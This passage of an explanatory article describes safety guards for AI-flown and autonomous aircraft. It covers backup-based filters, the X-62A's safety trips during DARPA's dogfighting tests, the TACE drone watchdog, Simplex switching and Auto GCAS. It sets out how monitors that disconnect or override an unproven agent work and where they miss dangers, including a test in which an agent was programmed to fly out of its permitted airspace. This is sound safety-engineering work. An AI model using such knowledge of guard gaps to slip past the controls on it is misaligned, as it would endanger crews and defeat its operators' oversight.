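| 1.5 g | 48° | 3,650 m | 4,050 m | 20.2 s |

The fallback has to change along with the limit. If the operator allowed only 2 g but the fallback still banked at 75 degrees, the upward part of the lift would support only about half the jet's weight, and the jet would sink during the turn.

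Whether the jet is safe depends on its heading as well as its distance from the fence. If it approaches at 30 degrees to the fence, it has to turn through only 30 degrees to fly parallel. It gets about 315 metres closer to the fence during a 2 g turn and another 200 metres closer during the two-second delay, so the guard can wait until the jet is about 520 metres away. A guard that always intervened at 2,750 metres would be safe at this speed, but it would prevent the agent from flying along the fence.

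### What the prediction depends on

A simulation's accuracy depends on its model of the vehicle. Singletary and colleagues treat the jet as a point mass and leave out wind. A 20-metre-per-second wind towards the fence would push the jet throughout the quarter-turn and the two seconds before it, bringing it about 400 metres closer to the fence than predicted. The jet in the example above would then cross the fence, even though the simulation showed 250 metres to spare. The designer can include the worst expected wind in the model or move the guard's fence inward by the distance that wind would push the jet. An error in the measured position would shift the path in the same way.

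Small errors also add up along the path. After five seconds the wind would have moved the jet only 100 metres. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and therefore less accurate. Ravaioli and colleagues recommend a highly accurate model for long predictions.

But the simulation must also be long enough for the fallback to reach the backup set. The 2 g turn takes 39 seconds, including the delay. If the guard simulated only 30 seconds and required a completed turn, the jet would fail the test even 50 kilometres from the fence. A longer simulation solves this but takes more computing time. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) describes this trade-off and proposes enlarging the backup set instead.

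For the jet, the designer could accept any state in which it is turning away and already flying parallel to or away from the fence. The simulation would then need to cover only the delay and the quarter-turn, about 21 seconds. Uzun and Daş let the guard enlarge the backup set during operation. The guard stores small regions around earlier fallback paths that it has shown to lead safely to the original set. A later simulation can stop as soon as it reaches a stored region. In their simulations, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter prediction than the standard method needed.

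The computer also checks the path only at separate points, so it could miss the jet crossing the fence between two of them. In the 2 g turn, the jet could go about half a metre past the fence undetected if the points are half a second apart, and about 53 metres if they are five seconds apart. Using closer points or a small extra margin would fix this.

### How a poor fallback makes the guard intervene early

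A safe fallback can still make the guard intervene earlier than necessary. Suppose the designer chose a turn at 30 degrees of bank for passenger comfort. Its radius is about 7,060 metres, so the guard would have to take over about 7.5 kilometres from the fence. The jet could turn back within 1.5 kilometres, but the guard checks only the manoeuvre it has been given.

Singletary and colleagues saw a milder form of this in flight, where their guard became active relatively far from the altitude floor. They suggest two remedies, optimising the fallback and adjusting how quickly the guard takes control from the pilot. But an overly aggressive fallback can also shrink the set of states from which the vehicle can recover, as Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. A turn that is too steep for the jet's g-limit is one example.

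Another remedy is to give the guard several fallbacks. Suppose a second fence runs along the jet's left side, 1,000 metres away. A left turn at 2 g would cross it, but a right turn would not. A guard that could only turn left would have to act long before the jet reached this corner. With both turns available, the guard simulates each and takes the larger value of $h_I$, so the state passes if either turn works. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, designed to keep aircraft from hitting each other, considers nine manoeuvres. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, one popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then use it.

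*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) joins the safe sets of several fallbacks into one. The combined set is safe because every state in it belongs to the safe set of at least one fallback, and that fallback can keep the vehicle inside its own safe set. In the paper's simulations of spacecraft with weak thrusters, where any single fallback gave only a small safe set, the combined set was much larger.

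Even a good fallback can cause unnecessary interventions if the guard checks only whether the fallback would work right now. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow corridor, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to hide in a side pocket, but the goal area was also safe. On the way from the pocket to the goal, the robot could reach a point where it was too late to turn back but not too late to get to the goal.

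In one comparison, two guards tested the fallback from the present state or a tenth of a second later. They left the agent's commands unchanged in 29 and 55 per cent of steps, and the robot never reached the goal. A third guard, gatekeeper, also tested letting the agent continue for up to ten seconds before the fallback took over. It left the commands unchanged in 88 per cent of steps, and the robot reached the goal. But gatekeeper has to predict the agent's actions several seconds ahead. It can do this by simulating the agent's control program, but a human pilot has no such program to simulate.

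## Disconnecting the agent when it reaches a limit

The simplest guard disconnects the agent as soon as a measured value reaches a preset threshold, without making any predictions. Engineers call this automatic cut-off a safety trip. Safety trips protected the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, the first fighter jet flown by machine-learning agents.

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School on Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and the school has used it for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. In FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, compares it to a simulator laboratory packed into an F-16. Engineers upgraded the jet in 2022 so it could run machine-learning agents, but they did not change the safety trips,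 which had been proven in the late 1990s.

### How the X-62A's trips work

During an experiment, the agent flies the jet while a safety pilot sits in the cockpit, ready to take over. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one of them, the system disengages the agent, stabilises the jet and gives control to the safety pilot, who then flies it as an ordinary F-16.

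The limits allow a smaller range of flight conditions than the F-16 can fly. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain that this gap gives the safety pilot room to recover. Their planned formation flight would use this jet or a similarly equipped Learjet. Their examples of monitored values include the position and speed of the control surfaces, the angle at which the air meets the wings, sideslip, load factor, airspeed, roll angle and roll rate.

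The gap has to cover whatever happens between the trip and the recovery. If a value can grow at a rate of at most $r$ and the system needs a time $\tau$ to stop the growth, the threshold must satisfy

$$x_{\text{trip}} \le x_{\max} - r\,\tau.$$

If a jet's structure can take 9 g, its load factor can rise by 5 g per second, and disconnecting the agent and easing the pull takes 0.3 seconds, the threshold can be no higher than 7.5 g. This calculation can replace simulating a fallback because the controls can reduce the load factor within a fraction of a second. A fixed threshold works less well for a fence, because the room a jet needs to turn varies.

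The first moments after the agent is disconnected can alarm the crew. Gray, who flew as a safety pilot with the AI agents, told The Air Current that "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. The jet may still be rolling or pulling hard at that point, so the stabilising step has to stop that motion before a person can sensibly take over.

After a trip, the agent also stays disconnected even when the measured value returns to normal. In the test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned, an engineer in the back seat switches the agent on at the start of each test point, a planned manoeuvre with set starting conditions. The safety pilot flies the jet between test points.

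### What the trips do not cover

The example values include speed, angles and loads but not position, so a jet can stay within every threshold and still cross a fence or hit another aircraft. In the planned test, a separate guard enforces the fence and the distance from the piloted lead aircraft. Minimum and maximum altitudes keep the jet clear of the ground. The safety pilot backs up the fence and collision checks and also watches for softer problems, such as losing sight of the lead aircraft.

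A guardrail must stay within the limits of any layer that can disconnect it. On the X-62A, a trip turns off the whole experimental system, which in the planned test includes both the neural network and the collision guard. If the collision guard commanded a turn hard enough to cause a trip, it would disconnect itself partway through the avoidance manoeuvre. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore require the guard to stay within the trip thresholds.

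A test conductor on the ground, who sees the jet's data and can speak to its pilot, can also stop the test, as can the pilot of the lead aircraft. If an unrelated aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes control until that aircraft has gone. An earlier X-62A project, Have Raider, relied even more on the crew. The jet carried an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft, but the system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

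### Why unproven agents could fly at low risk

Gray described the agents to The Air Current as "completely unproven robots". He also said that all the flight tests were classed as "low risk", meaning they added no danger beyond that of normal F-16 flying. The crew's safety depended mainly on the trips, the F-16's own controls and the safety pilot, and the school had long experience with all three.

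Invented numbers can illustrate this argument. If an agent causes one trip per flight hour, and the disconnection or the recovery fails once in a million trips, the agent causes an accident about once in a million hours. An agent that causes ten trips an hour causes accidents ten times as often. Even so, a poor agent with a very reliable trip can be safer than a good agent without one. The calculation covers only dangers that the trips monitor.

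The design of the trip system was also key to faster testing, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). His team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without raising new airworthiness or safety issues.

Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, warned that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The trips that disconnected the agent when it reached a limit made it possible to gather flight data without that certification.

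Valpiani describes the risk differently from Gray. In The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*, he says the jet's safety features allowed the team to take "elevated technical risk". The two accounts are compatible if Valpiani meant the risk that an agent would perform badly and Gray meant the danger to the aircraft and crew.

### The Air Combat Evolution flights

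DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to find out whether pilots could come to trust an autonomous aircraft in a dogfight. In a simulated contest in 2020, an agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022, in 12 flights that ACE shared with an AFRL programme. The AFRL agents fought a simulated enemy at long range, and the ACE agents fought simulated enemies in close dogfights. Together, the two programmes flew for more than 17 hours.

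ACE had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights with a crewed jet, while other accounts include the dogfights in the count. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. FLYING reports that engineers retrained the agents daily and rewrote flight control laws overnight for use the next morning. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that they also loaded changes while the jet waited to take off, and that the crew switched between versions of an agent in the air.

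In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a gradual build-up in which the agent flew defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose against the other jet. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

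The flights continued after the first dogfights. Fortune (2024) reported that there had been about two dozen similar flights by May 2024 and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. That month, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it.

### What the officials' safety claims cover

Valpiani told reporters that the agents had not violated any training rules, which American pilots follow to keep mock combat safe and ethical. The Pentagon, quoted by DefenseScoop, credited new methods of training and testing the agents to obey safety and combat rules. The safety rules required the agents to stay within the jet's flight limits and avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. The combat rules included keeping a clear line of fire.

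The agents learned some of these rules late. They taught themselves dogfighting in what the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, called "billions" of simulations, where they consistently beat human pilots. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the early simulations allowed an agent to break the aircraft by overloading it. The team added structural limits to the training before the live dogfights, and the trips would also have guarded against overload in flight.

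A third piece of software, a framework called ADOM, sat between the agents and the jet, and every agent needed it to fly the X-62A. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built ADOM and included the training rules and safety protocols in it. It is unclear from the laboratory's press release whether ADOM could block a command or only report a violation, so ADOM may have contributed to the clean record on training rules, along with the agents' training.

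Hefron also said that the pilots never had to take control away from the AI, and Kohler reports that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights. An automatic trip may still have occurred, because a trip disconnects the agent without anyone touching the switch. Hefron may have meant to rule out trips too, since the pilot has to fly the jet after one, but he did not say so.

Gray's statement that the trips "protect the airplane very, very well" and the AFRL official's remark about flying new agents within hours are both about the trips themselves, but neither man gave a number. None of these accounts gives the number of trips, the thresholds or how close the agents came to them. Officials also withheld the win–loss record of the dogfights, citing national security.

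The number of trips matters most for judging the agents. If they never caused a trip in 21 flights, they had learned to stay within the limits, but if they caused one on every flight, they relied heavily on the trips to keep them there. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about any single agent, because the software changed so much between flights. If one unchanged agent had made all 21 flights without needing to be stopped, it could still need stopping on as many as 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence.

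The record on training rules deserves more weight for mid-air collisions, because the monitored values that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list would not reveal that another jet was too close. Valpiani noted that F-16 and F/A-18 pilots had suffered dozens of these collisions over the last few decades. An agent that kept its distance probably did so because of its training, perhaps with help from ADOM. But an agent trains on a simulated jet, and Hefron acknowledged that the real flights differed from the simulations.

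### TACE, a watchdog for drones

Small drones carry no pilot, so a guard that disconnects the agent has to hand control to someone or something else. Johns Hopkins APL built such a guard, called TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments), for test ranges. Range managers needed it because they could not predict what an autonomous drone would do, yet they had to keep it away from people, other aircraft and closed airspace.

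*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes how TACE keeps an agent that directs a drone within limits. The agent chooses the waypoints, and the autopilot keeps the drone flying and steers it to them. The TACE "watchdog" sits between the two and receives the drone's position, speed and orientation. When the drone breaks a limit, the watchdog takes control away from the agent and sends its own commands to the autopilot. The developers nicknamed this the "Al Haig button", after the secretary of state who declared himself in charge when President Reagan was shot in 1981.

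The test director chooses the limits and the response to each violation before the flight. A violation may end the test, or suspend it while the director decides whether to resume, repeat the run or move on to another. A ground operator must always be able to fly the drone by remote control.

Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015) add in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* that the director or the range safety officer can change the limits during a flight. The watchdog is on board, so it does not need a reliable radio link. When the link is slow, the system sends safety messages first, so an emergency stop waits for at most one other message to finish.

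The same system can feed the agent false information about the world. A drone can then chase or evade simulated aircraft while the watchdog enforces limits around real ones. This makes tests less dangerous, since a collision with a simulated aircraft does no damage.

For the tests at Edwards, engineers also kept the watchdog independent of the agent by running them on separate Raspberry Pi computers, so that a crash in the agent's software could not disable the watchdog. A Johns Hopkins patent, *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016), goes further. It gives the watchdog its own navigation equipment, as Safeguard's design does, and adds a separate radio.

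The Edwards tests included ten scenarios and four kinds of limit: distance from other aircraft, loss of the radio link, limits of the drone itself such as a maximum bank angle, and spatial boundaries. In one scenario, two small Lynx drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and called the other, which came too close to the first. The watchdogs then stopped both from tracking the vehicle and sent them to circle at different points. Sending both to the same point would have brought them together again. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) reports further TACE flights at Edwards in February 2019.

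In a July 2023 test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, engineers programmed the agent on an Osprey MK III drone to fly out of its permitted airspace. According to King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, TACE disengaged the agent each time the drone was about to cross the boundary and sent the drone to a safe point. The team made five flights over three days, totaling 2.7 hours.

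Programming the violation in advance made this a better test of the guard than an ordinary flight, because a well-behaved agent might never approach the boundary and trigger the guard. The test was still narrow, with one small aircraft and one kind of limit. King does not report how many times the agent tried to leave or how much room remained when TACE acted.

It would be useful to know how much room remained when the watchdog acted at Eglin, because it acted before a violation there, whereas the Johns Hopkins papers mostly describe a watchdog that reacts to one. A drone flying at 20 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees needs about 70 metres to turn parallel to a boundary ahead of it. If the watchdog only reacted to violations, the test director would have to set its boundary at least that far inside the real one.

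### Missile evasion, live sensors and standard F-16s

In Have Remy, a later X-62A project in 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best ones advanced to more realistic simulations, and at least five took part in about half a dozen live flights that autumn. The missiles were simulated, and in some scenarios the agent had no chance of escape.

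The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". They took over once the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded safety parameters. Aerospace America does not report how often agents exceeded the parameters, or whether an automatic disconnect or the crew ended those runs.

A trip disconnects the agent only if a measured value reaches a threshold. It does not assess whether a manoeuvre is sensible, so an agent can find unfamiliar tactics, including ones that a human crew finds very unpleasant. One agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose away, whereas a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The crew floated up from their seats, and First Lieutenant James Wang, who was on board, called the flight "extremely nauseating".

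In April 2026 the school ran two more projects on the X-62A, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS. In HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. With a real sensor, the agent can also act on a false or missing detection. A disconnect triggered by load factor or roll rate does not check whether the agent has located its target correctly.

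HAVE HOLIDAYS is more directly about guardrails. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler lists three pieces of work: installing a third-party autonomous agent, testing "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from violating their users' limits, and adding chips to process sensor data. DefenseScoop's account suggests that the team used the third-party agent to test the rules.

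That combination would be a realistic trial, because an operator who buys an agent from another company may not know how it works inside.

But neither account gives any results. They do not specify which limits the rules enforced, whether the agent ever tried to break one, or whether the rules disconnected the agent, switched to a fallback or changed its commands. It is unclear whether the safety rules were tested in the air. HAVE HOLIDAYS shows that the Air Force is working on new guards for operator-set limits, but it provides no public evidence yet that they work.

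AI agents have also flown aircraft other than the X-62A. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that one was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a joint programme with the Air Force that converts ordinary F-16s into testbeds for autonomy. DARPA plans to use the converted aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which will test several agents in combat beyond visual range and eventually in groups of aircraft.

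A VENOM pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement does not mention automatic disconnects like those on the X-62A. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the F-16's own protections against excessive loads presumably remain. But if VENOM does not keep the agent within a narrower range of flight conditions than the F-16 allows, its pilots have less room to recover than the X-62A's crew. An agent that is low risk on the X-62A is therefore not necessarily low risk on a VENOM jet.

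### The price of disconnecting

A safety trip has few parts, and engineers can test each threshold separately. The X-62A's trips have also been in use since the 1990s. These advantages make trips a strong choice for a first flight with an unknown agent.

The main drawback of disconnecting the agent is that every trip ends the task. On a test flight, the crew usually loses one test point and can set up another. In a real mission, a trip could mean abandoning a search or leaving a formation at a bad moment. Singletary and colleagues argue that such trips can be too restrictive for aircraft that need to fly close to their limits. In September 2024, they flew a guard on the X-62A that modified commands instead.

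Setting the threshold involves a compromise. Lowering the 7.5 g trip in the earlier example to 6 g would leave more room for a slow recovery, but it would also disconnect an agent that made a safe 6.5 g turn. Developers can train the agent to avoid crossing the threshold, which makes trips rarer without weakening the protection they provide. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues suggest ending a simulated training run whenever the agent crosses a trip threshold, so that it gains nothing by going further.

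The handover also requires a pilot who is fit to take control. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list reasons a pilot may be unfit, including distraction, overload, disorientation and loss of consciousness under high g. A violent manoeuvre can both trigger the disconnection and incapacitate the pilot. Automatic stabilisation helps because the pilot does not have to take the controls at once, but it does not set the jet's course. After a nose-to-nose pass, steadying the aircraft may leave it pointing at other traffic.

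An aircraft without a crew has no safety pilot on board. ACE is meant to help the Air Force develop uncrewed fighters, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of them. A pilot on the ground can replace the safety pilot only while the radio link works and there is enough time. TACE instead hands the drone to its autopilot and sends it to a set point, which requires a working autopilot, enough fuel and a safe path to that point. A fast jet whose agent is disconnected while the jet is upside down in a dogfight would first need an automatic manoeuvre that reliably returns it to level flight.

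## Switching to a prepared fallback

A safety trip leaves a pilot to fly the aircraft. If there is no pilot, or the pilot is unconscious, the guard needs another controller to take over. The Simplex architecture keeps one ready. It consists of an unproven controller that normally controls the vehicle (the agent), a simple, trusted one that only has to keep the vehicle safe (the fallback), and a rule that determines which of the two is in control.

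### Origins in factory upgrades

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), three years before the paper to which Nagarajan and colleagues trace run time assurance. They wanted to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software without stopping work. In one of their examples, a research department found a way to improve a plant's output, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars.

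The usual protection against computer failure was to run the same program on several machines and follow the majority. Majority voting does not make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade one machine out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, those two form the majority, and a bug in the new version can affect how the plant is controlled. Sha and colleagues therefore judged controllers by whether they kept the plant within its requirements, even if their outputs differed. They compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which work differently from the pressurised cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

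In this design, a "safety unit" contains the trusted controller. The new software can communicate with the rest of the system only through this unit, so the unit can cut it off. The safety unit can also run at a higher priority, so a faulty program stuck in a loop cannot use up the processor time the unit needs.

To demonstrate the design, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving. Audience members could rewrite the controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

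### The switching algorithm

If the designer has computed a safe set in advance, the decision rule is short. The guard predicts the next state under the agent's command and uses the fallback if that state lies outside the set. For most aircraft the guard has to simulate the fallback instead. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give an algorithm that takes the current state $x$ and the agent's command $u_{\text{des}}$ and goes through these steps in every control cycle:

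1. Predict the state one step ahead if the agent's command goes through, $x_{\text{cand}} = F(x, u_{\text{des}})$, where $F$ is the model of the vehicle.
2. Simulate the fallback from $x_{\text{cand}}$ for $N$ steps.
3. Check that every state on the simulated path before the last breaks no limit, and that the last one lies in the backup set, where the fallback can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.
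4. If the path passes, send $u_{\text{des}}$.
5. Otherwise, send the fallback's command for the current state, $u_b(x)$.

The jet flying towards a fence at 200 metres per second needs 2,750 metres for its 2 g turn, including the two-second delay. If the guard runs ten times a second, the jet covers 20 metres per cycle. When the agent commands straight flight at 2,780 metres from the fence, the guard predicts that the jet will be 2,760 metres away after one cycle. The simulated turn from there clears the fence by 10 metres, so the guard allows the command.

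In the next cycle the predicted distance is 2,740 metres, and the simulated turn crosses the fence by 10 metres. The guard rejects the command and begins the turn from 2,760 metres, which the previous cycle showed to be safe.

The prediction in the first step is essential. A guard that simulated the fallback only from the current state would detect no problem at 2,760 metres and would let the jet continue. It would detect the problem at 2,740 metres, when the turn could no longer keep the jet inside the fence.

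The algorithm also has to start from a state that passes the test. If the crew switched on the guard 2,700 metres from the fence, the guard would reject the agent's command, but the fallback would cross the fence too. An operator can avoid this by configuring the guard not to engage the agent until the current state passes.

Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the fallback. Some verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch thoroughly before operation. Others accept an unproven fallback, even a neural network, because the guard simulates each recovery path before relying on it. If the fallback fails to produce a safe path in some cycle, the vehicle follows the last path that passed simulation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues write that both approaches allow formal guarantees, but the second depends more on the simulation because nobody has checked the manoeuvre in advance.

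### Giving control back

After switching to the fallback, the guard needs a rule for when to return control to the agent. An unlatched guard returns it as soon as the agent's command passes the test again. A latched guard keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a decision by a human operator.

Unlatched switching can cause chatter, a rapid alternation between the two controllers. Suppose the farmer's drone is creeping east at 1 metre per second and is 5 centimetres inside the guard's line. The agent wants to continue east, and the fallback flies west at the same speed. Ignoring the time the drone needs to reverse, a guard that runs ten times a second would produce this sequence:

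| Cycle | Distance inside the line | Agent's command would lead to | Controller used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | 5 cm outside | Fallback |
| 2 | 15 cm | 5 cm inside | Agent |
| 3 | 5 cm | 5 cm outside | Fallback |
| 4 | 15 cm | 5 cm inside | Agent |

The drone never crosses the line, but it reverses direction ten times a second. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and make a ride unpleasant.

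If the farmer sets the fallback to stay on until the drone is 20 metres inside the line, an agent that keeps heading east will take about 20 seconds to reach the line again, so the drone reverses every 20 seconds instead of every tenth of a second. This reduces wear on the motors, but the drone still drains its battery flying back and forth. After several activations in a row, the guard could reasonably keep the agent disengaged and prompt the farmer for instructions.

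How long the latch should hold depends on the purpose of the fallback. If the agent has made a single mistake, a recovery controller can perform one emergency manoeuvre and give control back as soon as possible. If the agent has misbehaved and the operator no longer trusts it, a reversionary controller is more suitable. It takes over and completes the rest of the task, though usually less well than the agent would.

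### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex guard for the F-16, with a human pilot in place of the agent. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. These crashes can happen when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

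The system combines precise navigation, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. Its one fallback is to roll the jet until its wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. The guard continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the guard takes control. It holds the manoeuvre until the jet is on course to clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot, so it stays in control for only a few seconds.

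A fixed altitude threshold would work badly here. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft in a 5 g pull-up loses about 24 metres from a 10-degree dive but about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. In the steeper dive, it loses about another 220 metres for each second spent rolling the wings level. A threshold high enough for the steep dive would make ordinary low flying impossible.

#### The May 2016 recovery

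Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the best-known recovery to 5 May 2016. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, identifies the pilot by his call sign, Ocho, and describes him as a trainee from an allied nation with the Arizona Air National Guard. He passed out over the desert while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, and the turn became a dive. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe what followed:

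| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Above 17,000 ft | The jet begins to dive |
| 12,500 ft | The instructor, in another jet, radios "two recover" |
| 11,000 ft | A cockpit voice has just warned "altitude, altitude"; the instructor calls again |
| 9,000 ft | The instructor calls a third time, and Auto GCAS takes control |
| About 8,000 ft | The cockpit voice changes to "pull up" |
| Less than 3,000 ft above the ground | The jet recovers |

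The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet per second. The instructor's three calls took about four seconds. He had recognised the danger in time, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond to him or to the cockpit warnings.

According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. Popular Science reports two similar cases over Nevada, in which the system activated about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground and the pilots also woke and helped. The system began the recovery in all three cases, but the accounts do not establish how far above the ground the aircraft would have stayed without the pilots' help.

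#### Keeping pilots from turning it off

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and it protects nobody when it is off. During development, one pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false fly-up, a nuisance activation in which the jet suddenly pulls up with no ground in its path.

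To do no harm, the system does not activate during aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow or at too high an angle to the airflow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The second requirement rules out activations during landing. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

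The designers still had to decide when an activation would be too early. They measured each activation by its "time available", which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and larger for earlier activations. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety.

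The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have pulled up before the time available fell below this limit, so any later activation counts as nuisance-free. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 325 metres in 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS can therefore wait until an attentive pilot would have acted and still have room for its manoeuvre and a margin for error.

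Because no single buffer suits every flight, pilots can choose a normal mode or a "min" mode, whose smaller buffers allow very low flying with less protection. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could switch it off and because its recovery manoeuvre matched their training.

#### The record in service

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the test programme included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, roughly one every five minutes. The system entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved.

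Lockheed Martin's count is one higher, at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Neither count comes with the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent, so neither gives a success rate. AFRL's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions is an estimate of its potential. Some crashes remain possible because the system is designed not to act during landing, at very low speed or after certain failures.

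Some F-16s still fly without the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 while its fleet was waiting for the system. The newspaper Liberty Times reports, in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), that Taiwan then asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up the work, and that new flight-control software has been in testing since July. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

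Auto GCAS's record is good evidence that an automatic fallback can work in ordinary service, without test engineers to help, but it is weaker evidence about guards for AI agents. Human pilots rarely need the system, which has made about a dozen credited saves in twelve years across more than 600 US jets. An AI agent might need its guard far more often, and each activation is another chance for the guard to fail.

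### Several dangers and several fallbacks

Auto GCAS can use a single manoeuvre because an F-16 can usually climb away from the ground. A small drone may be unable to climb over a ridge and have to turn instead. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft therefore consider three or more manoeuvres.

The choice becomes harder when the aircraft faces several dangers at once. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) gives each danger its own monitor and recovery controller. A central decision module responds to the most critical danger first, then the next, much as a human pilot would. Engineers can check each monitor separately and add new ones easily, but the decision module becomes harder to verify.

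Handling dangers one at a time can also break a limit that a combined manoeuvre would not. Suppose an aircraft must pull up immediately to clear a hill and will reach a geofence in six seconds. If the pull-up takes three seconds and the turn away from the fence takes four, doing both in sequence takes seven, and the aircraft crosses the fence. A five-second climbing turn would avoid both the hill and the fence. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues acknowledge that EVAA can violate a geofence in this way, which may or may not be acceptable.

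The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) plans for the ground and other aircraft together. When another aircraft is on a collision course near the ground, the system first discards every manoeuvre that would fly the aircraft into the ground, then chooses among the rest. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues expect this design to produce better manoeuvres, but to cost much more and take much longer to develop.

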